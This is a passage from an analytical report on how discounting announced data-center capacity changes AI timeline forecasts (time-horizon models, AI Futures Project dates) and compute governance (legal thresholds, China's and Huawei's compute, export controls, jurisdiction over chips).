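The largest possible run also depends on whether a laboratory can combine its data centers. Dean assumed that OpenAI could not do this well in 2024. OpenAI rented chips from at least three companies, and Dean doubted that the connections between sites were good enough to support a larger run than its main cluster of about 100,000 H100s could handle alone. Four months on that cluster would give about 3 × 10^26 operations. However, Epoch AI lists training across more clusters as one way for laboratories to keep growing once their runs reach the useful limit.

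Pretraining across several sites is difficult because the sites have to keep their copies of the model the same. Each site processes different text and then sends the others its proposed changes. In an invented example, a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, requires sending 2 terabytes per exchange. This takes 1.6 seconds over a connection carrying 10 terabits per second and 16 seconds over one carrying 1 terabit per second. If the sites stop computing to exchange changes after every 20 seconds of work, the faster connection adds 8% to the training time and the slower one adds 80%. Laboratories can reduce the delay by exchanging changes less often or while the chips keep working.

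RL is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which any site with a copy of the model can do. Each site then has to send back only the attempts and their scores, though it still needs regular updates to its copy.

The laboratory's largest site is therefore safer to forecast from when a run is mostly pretraining, unless there is evidence of fast connections between sites. The laboratory's total capacity is a better guide to the maximum size of a run that is mostly RL. If Dean is right that RL and similar work will make up at least 90% of training in 2027, a delay at one large campus will affect the size of the largest run less than it would have in 2024.

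## How the discount changes AI timelines

Many forecasts of AI progress take compute as an input, so overcounting future compute makes their predicted dates for each level of capability too early. The size of the error depends on how much of the expected compute fails to arrive and how fast the rest grows. Fast growth soon makes up the shortfall, so even a large overcount may move a date by only a year or so.

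### From a shortfall to a delay

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow by a factor *g* every year, but only a share *h* of the forecast amount exists on any given date. Compute still has to grow by a factor of 1/*h* to reach the level expected for that date. The time this takes is

delay in years = ln(1/h) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If only a quarter arrives, compute has to quadruple. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that takes 1.39 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.5 years.

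The next table uses three growth rates that forecasters apply to different quantities. The 76% column uses the share that Epoch AI's five gigawatt sites reached by the end of July 2026.

| Growth per year | What has grown, or may grow, at this rate | 76% arrives | Half arrives | A quarter arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | AI chips sold worldwide | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 3.4-fold | The leading company's compute, as Dean forecast it | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
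| 5-fold | Frontier training runs up to 2024, at the top of Epoch AI's range | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |

The share *h* differs from the discount factor because it also covers existing capacity. In the earlier illustration, with 30 GW installed and 60 GW announced, counting every announcement gives 135 million H100e and counting a quarter of them gives 45 million. This makes *h* a third, so the delay at 2.5-fold annual growth is 1.2 years instead of the 1.5 years that the discount factor of 0.25 would give. When chips are scarcer than buildings, a failed site doesn't change the world total and causes no delay.

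A company can also protect its research from a compute shortage by serving fewer users. Suppose it gets half the compute it expected but raises the share for research and development from 50% to 70% (both shares are invented). Its research compute is then 70% of the forecast amount, and if compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the delay falls from about seven months to three and a half.

The same formula gives the error from an undercount. If a forecaster counts only a quarter of some announced capacity and three-quarters of it arrives, actual compute is three times the forecast. The predicted dates are too late by 1.2 years at 2.5-fold growth, 0.9 years at 3.4-fold and 0.7 years at 5-fold. For sites already under construction, Uptime's 25% rule would therefore cause a larger error than applying no discount, which would make the dates only about 0.3 years too early.

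### Why slower growth matters more

A fixed discount delays every date by the same amount. If growth is slower than forecast, the delay is longer for later dates. A level of compute expected in *T* years takes *T* × ln(forecast growth) ÷ ln(actual growth) years. The next table compares the two errors, starting from a forecast of 3.4-fold growth.

| Years until the level was expected | Delay if half the compute is missing | Delay if growth is 2.5-fold |
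|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 0.6 years | 3.4 years |

The leading laboratories' growth will quite likely slow, because they can't keep raising their share of the world's compute for long. If the leading company's share stopped rising, Dean's 3.4-fold growth would fall to 2.25-fold, and each year of forecast growth would take a year and a half. Longer lead times would also lower the growth rate.

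A discount that increases with distance has the same effect. Keeping 76% of the forecast compute for each year ahead reduces 3.4-fold annual growth to 2.6-fold, and after five years only a quarter of the forecast compute has arrived. The delay is 1.1 years in the first table, which is based on 3.4-fold growth, but catching up at 2.6-fold takes 1.4 years. Forecasters should therefore calculate the delay using the growth rate of the compute that arrives, not the forecast rate.

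### A model that links task length to compute

These are delays in compute, and a forecaster still has to work out how they affect AI's abilities. The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which measures ability by the time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

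The model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory can double its effective compute by using twice as many operations or by finding a method that needs half as many. In the second, laboratories improve algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. New ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

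Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the result is

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

where *c* is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic, so that halving a growth rate doubles the time needed for each doubling. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

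The constant *c* has two components. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that with algorithms held fixed, a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%, so doubling compute makes it 1.37 times as long. They also cite an estimate for OpenAI that a 1% increase in research inputs eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.95%. Together these give a *c* of about 0.89, so the time horizon grows nearly as fast as compute, as it did in OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025.

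In this model, the delays in the first table apply to abilities as well as compute. If research compute stays at a quarter of the forecast while growing 2.5-fold a year, AI systems eventually reach each time horizon 1.5 years later than forecast.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right and the algorithms stay the same, training compute and time horizon should form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes, built with practically the same methods but very different amounts of compute.

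They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The fit explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the largest had less than the ideal amount of text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same pretraining loss. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

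The fit is good over about four powers of ten, but it tests only the first part of the model. It shows that more training compute lengthens the time horizon at a steady rate, but doesn't test whether experimental compute is what improves algorithms. Two families of older open models are also a narrow basis for predicting what frontier models will do in the 2030s, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

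### Four years late, or seven

One forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025 and the assumption that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability and two years for one-week tasks at 50%.

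A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose, hypothetically, that progress falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due a year later now takes three years and arrives two years late. One due at the start of 2030 arrives four years late, and one due in mid-2031 arrives seven years late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. AI will manage month-long tasks 80% of the time later than it manages them half the time, so more of the progress toward the 80% milestone happens after the slowdown.

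The delays would be longer if returns to compute diminish, which the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

The forecast's delays now look too long, partly because OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. The latest plan implies that compute will grow roughly 2.5-fold a year after 2026 (65% more spending, with each dollar buying 49% more compute), compared with about fourfold before. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would then grow at about two-thirds of its old rate, and a milestone due three years into the slowdown would arrive about 1.6 years late.

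AI may also reach one-month tasks before any slowdown starts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at 16 hours or more. If that is the horizon at 50% success, a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is at most 3.4 doublings away. That many doublings would take about two years at seven months each, or a little over one year at the four-month pace some forecasters see in recent data. But METR says 16 hours is close to the longest horizon its current tasks can measure, so it may be hard to tell when a model reaches one month.

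### Did progress and compute grow in step?

The model assumes that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. But Epoch AI has since found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that growth in METR's time horizon became about 40% faster in October 2024 and growth in Epoch AI's own capabilities index became 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate through 2024 and 2025, so faster compute growth is unlikely to explain these changes.

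Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The acceleration could still fit the compute model if laboratories made a one-time shift to using their chips more productively. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, suggested this in December 2025 and expected progress to slow toward its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of training compute. If he is right, the recent pace is a poor guide to progress when compute growth slows.

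### How much of research is compute?

The assumption that experimental compute alone improves algorithms matters more. It leaves no role for additional researchers, human or AI, and so rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model holds only until such a process begins.

They also added human researchers to the equation. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small only because human staff grows slowly. If AI made the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year, the same equation would put the slowdown at about a third. Progress with halved compute growth would then be only around 15% slower than with human researchers and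 fast compute growth.

Compute plays a smaller role in other models than in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, attributes 12% to 35% of research output to labor and the rest to compute. In Tadepalli's model, labor counts for slightly more than compute. The next table shows how fast software would improve if a laboratory lost half its research compute but kept its workforce, assuming that doubling both inputs doubles progress.

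| Model | Compute's share | Speed of software progress after losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, main model | 100% | 50% |
| METR | 65% to 88% | 54% to 64% |
| Tadepalli | 45% | 73% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with staff | 33% | 80% |

Little data supports any of these shares. Kwa calls the inputs to the METR model educated guesses. A laboratory's workforce and compute usually grow together, so it is hard to tell from its history which of them caused the progress.

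Anthropic is the most important test case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and perhaps 80% of the speedup is due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

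Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high an estimate of AI's share of the speedup, because counting the extra chips that more productive researchers receive lowers that share to less than half. That would make Anthropic's progress more vulnerable to a compute shortage than METR's estimate implies. AIs that do research also run on chips, so a severe shortage would reduce the research workforce as well as the experiments.

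### When algorithms keep improving

Anthropic's leaders stress algorithms more than chips. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Sam McCandlish and Kaplan both attribute recent progress to more efficient training, which lets a model do better with the same compute or less.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Whitfill and colleagues, because better algorithms may come from a growing budget for experiments. But their model's numbers imply that if training compute stays flat while experimental compute keeps growing at its usual pace, the time horizon grows about half as fast as before. Some of Anthropic's frontier models needed only small training runs in 2026, when METR found that the company's progress was speeding up. This points to a larger role for algorithms than the model implies, though the evidence is only suggestive because Anthropic hasn't published how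 its training compute changed from year to year.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It then separates the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI summarizes the software gain as sixfold a year, meaning that matching a given capability takes about a sixth of the training compute it took a year earlier. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain a year from their own data, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

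A LessWrong post from December 2025, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a rate ten times the sixfold annual rate of Ho and colleagues. A commenter replied that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with much less compute. The sixfold rate is a safer basis for a forecast.

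If algorithms improve *a*-fold a year whatever happens to compute, effective compute grows by *g* × *a* a year. The delay becomes

delay in years = ln(1/h) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))

The next table shows the delay in months if only a quarter of the forecast compute arrives. If half arrives, each delay is half as long.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithms depend entirely on compute | 3.5-fold gains regardless | 6-fold gains regardless |
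|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 3.4-fold | 13.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 5-fold | 10.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

If algorithms improve independently of compute, correcting a fourfold overcount of capacity delays the projected timeline by five to eight months, rather than by as much as a year and a half. The growth rate of compute also affects the delay less, because it is only part of the total growth rate.

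The disagreement matters more if the slowdown lasts. Suppose compute growth halves, from 3.4-fold to about 1.8-fold a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a milestone that was five years away moves to ten. If algorithmic gains continue at sixfold a year regardless, it moves to only 6.3. The delay is therefore either five years or a little over one, depending on the forecaster's view of algorithms, and that difference is larger than most choices of discount factor would produce.

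Software progress probably depends partly on compute growth. Ho and colleagues measured software gains in years when compute was also growing fast, and some of those gains might not have happened if it had grown more slowly. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that some estimates of software progress can change nearly tenfold when their assumptions are relaxed. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few methods that work best in large training runs.

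Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the last possibility with invented numbers. Switching to a mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A laboratory with less compute would get less out of the same idea. The loss from a one-time shortfall is small. If the benefit in Davidson's example grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the design would still make a run a quarter as large about 3.4 times as efficient. Years of slow growth would cause a larger loss, because the laboratory would miss many successive increases in compute.

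The delay from a one-time overcount therefore probably lies between the first and last columns of the table. Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests it is closer to the last column, although nobody has yet observed what happens to algorithmic progress when a leading laboratory's compute stops growing.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates respond

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, combines all these effects in its timeline model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model tracks compute for training and experiments, human researchers, and the work that AI takes over from them. Growth in compute and staff can slow, which delays progress, while automation speeds it up. In most simulations, most progress toward human-level AI comes from software.

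The model's first version, in December 2025, predicted a superhuman coder much later than the model behind AI 2027 had. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes the five years to four changes:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years |
| New estimates for other settings, mainly the time horizon trend | about 1 year |
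| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experimental compute as an input to research | about 1 year |

Slower compute growth accounts for at most one of the five years, and some of that year comes from slower hiring. Including experimental compute had an equally large effect, because extra researchers alone then can't speed up progress as much.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) tests the effect more directly. It estimates that AI had progressed at 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. This delays the end by a full year and the start by somewhat less, as expected from Whitfill and colleagues'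 reasoning about harder milestones.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that companies' compute was growing mostly as AI 2027 had predicted, but that probably no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. AI abilities had improved considerably in the meantime. If they are right about the training runs, a discount on the largest run would have predicted the pace of progress in 2025 poorly.

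The model's compute growth slows further after 2030. The simpler METR model roughly copies that part of the schedule, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold, with the rate falling gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Kwa still gets a median date of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research, even though his model leaves out several effects that would speed up progress. In the METR note's sensitivity tests, the date depended most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Those tests did not vary the compute schedule.

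Assumptions about task length can affect timelines far more than compute does. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Model, the setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the last could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the model's developers changed their method in August 2026. The model can now also extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers or from AI companies' revenue (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

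The August version also simulates the leading model's training run. An improved algorithm now helps only after the company has trained a model with it, which makes the final stages somewhat slower. The change also lets the group test what would happen if a company had less compute. However, the simulation's compute figures dated from the previous December. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had since become more optimistic about AI investment, so the figures may have been too low.

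The group's dates have nevertheless moved mostly because of evidence about AI's effect on research. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term refers roughly to AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

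METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that the report implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

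If they are right, discounting announced capacity will hardly affect the date, because companies will do most of the relevant work on chips they already have or in buildings under construction. Even if only 76% of the expected compute arrived, the delay would be less than three months with compute growing 3.4-fold a year, or about one month if algorithms also improved sixfold a year.

Tadepalli's objection applies to this forecast too, since a speedup that came largely from more compute would be harder to sustain. If AI speeds up research less than the group expects and the milestone depends on data centers planned for the 2030s, slower compute growth would delay the milestone considerably. If compute doubled each year instead of growing 2.6-fold, each year of expected growth would take about 1.4 years.

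## How the discount changes compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and power it needs, which governments can count more easily than they can judge software. Such rules rely on forecasts of how much compute there will be, who will control it and where it will run. When a rule relies on a forecast, overcounting and undercounting by the same factor often do very different amounts of harm, whereas in a timeline they shift the date by equal amounts in opposite directions.

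### Legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

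Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above given levels of training compute. It first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from the cost of the chips, their speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how much compute the other notable models released that year use, based on the distribution from 2010 to 2024. This step also requires an assumption about how many models use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, and a projection of how many notable models developers release each year.

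| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First models above 10^28 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

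The forecast treats a base model and its later versions as one, so a regulator who counts every version would find more.

Epoch AI had already discounted these scenarios to account for limits on power. In its first drafts, the scenarios required more electricity for training in 2030 than seemed feasible, so it cut the cost of the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The median scenario still requires about 50 GW for training. The aggressive one requires 700 GW, almost twice the capacity Europe 2031 projects for all AI uses worldwide in 2031.

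The median count is not very sensitive to further errors in capacity. If every run turns out smaller by the same factor, the count follows roughly the same path but later. Training compute grows 4.6-fold a year in the median scenario, so halving every run delays the count by about five months. The next table applies such delays to the growth between the 80 models expected by 2028 and the 235 expected by 2030.

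| Size of runs compared with the forecast | Delay | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | none | 235 |
| Half | 5 months | about 185 |
| A quarter | 11 months | about 145 |
| A tenth | 18 months | about 105 |

Even if the forecast count is four times too high, well over 100 models would still exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Training runs of that size are ordinary by then in this forecast, so the count depends more on how many models developers release than on the size of the largest data center. Capacity matters much more for a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, which only the largest clusters could reach.

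A regulator who undercounts the models above the threshold will have too few staff to check them. Overcounting wastes some staff time and could lead the regulator to raise the threshold too soon. Epoch AI warns that regulators would need either more capacity or a threshold that rises over time. A regulator expecting 235 models might raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, which would exempt the leading laboratories if they then kept their training runs small.

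Some leading models already fall below California's threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, because the duty to publish a safety plan falls on the developer. But the duty to publish a report with each release does not apply to the smaller models, and a company that never did a large run would not be covered at all. The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably still covers these Claude models. Nesov's guess for Opus, 0.7 × 10^26, is seven times that threshold, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is capable enough.

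Better algorithms will weaken both compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 will take 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, barely above the EU threshold. At a sixfold rate it will take 2.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. A forecaster could discount announced data center capacity perfectly and still misjudge which models the law will cover. A second test, such as a company's research spending or a model's results in dangerous-capability evaluations, would make the rules less dependent on the size of a single training run.

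### China's share depends on the unit

According to Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e. For both figures to hold, each H100e in China must use about 2.5 times as much power as one elsewhere.

A single site shows the same gap. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of Colossus 2, or 5.5% if Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.475 million H100e for Colossus 2 is right. Horinger's 170 MW of IT power is 18% of the 946 MW that Colossus 2 had in June.

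Counting buildings would have greatly overstated the campus's AI capacity. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the northern ones have few cooling towers and probably hold ordinary servers. The other two zones have four apparently finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW. Because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the four buildings will use 216 MW once all of them are running. The last is due to open in late December 2026, so the figure for now is 170 MW. To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. That gives 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

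Gigawatts will probably become an even worse measure of China's position. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to open in early 2028 and add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. That is about 3,600 W of IT power per H100e, up from 2,100 W at the site today, because the newer Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100. At that rate, a gigawatt of facility power would support about 200,000 H100e, a tenth of what a gigawatt of Rubin chips provides.

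The discount matters for reading Chinese announcements. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek is building a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw about a gigawatt. The first 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips planned for it would equal about 80,000 H100 equivalents, the same as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve users rather than to train models, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

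Other estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all Chinese data centers at over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the US, and notes that published estimates for China differ 15-fold. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese engineer who puts the current share at 21%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only large AI systems and sorts them by location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad in its total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

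| What the estimate counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power of all data centers | 22% | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Computing capacity of all kinds | 21% | Li |
| Known AI supercomputers in China, early 2025 | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI chips that Chinese companies can use, in H100e | 14% | ChinaTalk |
| AI chips that China owns, in gigawatts | 11% | Europe 2031 |
| AI chips that China owns, in H100e | 5% | Europe 2031 |

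The 14% and 5% figures are the most relevant to who can train the largest models. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's. Europe 2031 expects China's share in gigawatts to reach 15% by 2031. If Chinese chips still needed 2.5 times as much power by then, its share in H100e would be less than 7%.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output

US officials' estimates of how many chips Huawei could make went from far too low to apparently too high within six months. In June 2025, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In December, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, quoted reports that the White House had considered estimates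 of "a few million" for 2026.

Outside analysts also disagreed. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected 805,000 chips in 2025 and then a sharp fall unless Huawei found more foreign memory. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used a main case and a deliberately aggressive one. The last row of the table gives Epoch AI's later estimates, though the 2026 figure is still partly a projection.

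| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | 200,000 | "a few million" |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese memory only in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The official figure for 2025 was a quarter of what Huawei seems to have made, partly because it covered only chips Huawei could make within China, while Huawei was drawing on foreign stockpiles. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how a proxy company obtained about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC for Huawei, enough for roughly a million H100e. Huawei also had foreign memory. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of it to China in the month between the announcement of new US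 controls and their enforcement. Nobody announced any of this compute, so a discount on announcements could not have accounted for it.

The low forecast for 2026 failed for a different reason. Epoch AI estimates that half of that year's chips use slower memory, which China can make in large quantities. Those chips are also weaker, so the 1.5 million chips amount to only 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what NVIDIA will produce. Somala and Bye (2026) put the gap at roughly 25-fold in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

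### What each figure implies for export controls

The "few million" estimate supported loosening the controls, because if Huawei could soon supply China anyway, blocking NVIDIA's H200 would cost NVIDIA sales without slowing China much. Tom's Hardware reports that the estimate contributed to the decision to allow H200 sales, although Huawei was reportedly planning only 600,000 910C chips for 2026.

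McGuire takes lower figures as evidence of the opposite, that the controls work. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much compute as NVIDIA in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Huawei's 2025 output did reach the aggressive figure, and the conclusion still holds. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule implementing the H200 decision could permit exports of up to a million chips. Because an H200 computes about as fast as an H100, that many would more than double the compute China would get from Huawei alone in 2026.

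A high forecast can also support tighter controls. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to have far more processors than memory, so they wanted the US to stop memory from reaching China. Epoch AI's figures support their position, because Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. A low forecast can make officials complacent. Kessler presented the forecast of 200,000 with a warning against a "false sense of security".

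An August 2025 proposal by the House Select Committee on the CCP would tie the US limit on chip exports to a yearly intelligence assessment of China's chip quality and output. If that assessment were too high, US companies could sell China better chips than lawmakers intended, and if it were too low, the limit would be too strict. If official estimates were as unstable as those of 2025, the limit could swing widely from year to year.

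### Who has authority over the chips

Inspections, power limits and checks on customers require a government with authority over the data center. A forecast used for governance therefore needs to include where the compute is as well as how much there is.

The 5 GW campus announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is the largest example outside the US. At the time, 5 GW would have been a substantial part of the world's AI capacity, but the developers scheduled only 200 MW, or 4% of it, to open in 2026. Planned chip exports were similar in scale to that 200 MW. According to McGuire, the US planned to sell 35,000 GB300s to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. These would draw about 120 MW if each contains one chip and 240 MW if each contains two, which is 2% to 5% of the announced campus's capacity.

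Europe 2031 includes the full 5 GW in its list of almost 24 GW of large projects outside the US, China and Europe, though it notes that such projects carry more risk. A discount factor of 0.25 would leave about 6 GW. Europe 2031 also argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a region that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Overcounting capacity exaggerates that protection for both the Emirates and Europe. Europe's share may fall by more than half once its announcements are discounted.

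When chips are scarce, a failed campus hardly changes the world total, but it can change which government has authority over the chips. If the Abu Dhabi campus stalls and its chips go to Texas, US regulators gain direct access to hardware they would otherwise have supervised through export licenses and an agreement with another country. Forecasters interested in jurisdiction should therefore discount each site separately, even in years when chip supply sets the total.

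An undercount is more likely where the user and the site are in different countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), which is the largest part of China's compute. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A tally by location counts the Johor chips as Malaysian, and a device that checked their position would show them where the export license allows them to be.

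ChinaTalk doubts that China can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader replied that this delay should not prevent training and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since a company can run the whole training job at the foreign site.

Rented foreign compute could grow quickly. ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports a forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date, because the US moved in November 2026 to restrict both smuggling and foreign rentals (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Ending the rentals completely would remove over a third of ChinaTalk's total.

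Laws that apply where a company sells its model are less affected by these errors. The EU AI Act covers a model on the European market regardless of where the developer trained it.

### Monitoring, caps and pauses

An agreement to cap or pause AI training works only if its monitors can find nearly all the compute that could be used to violate it. Announcements don't help much, because a company planning to evade a cap would not announce its data center.

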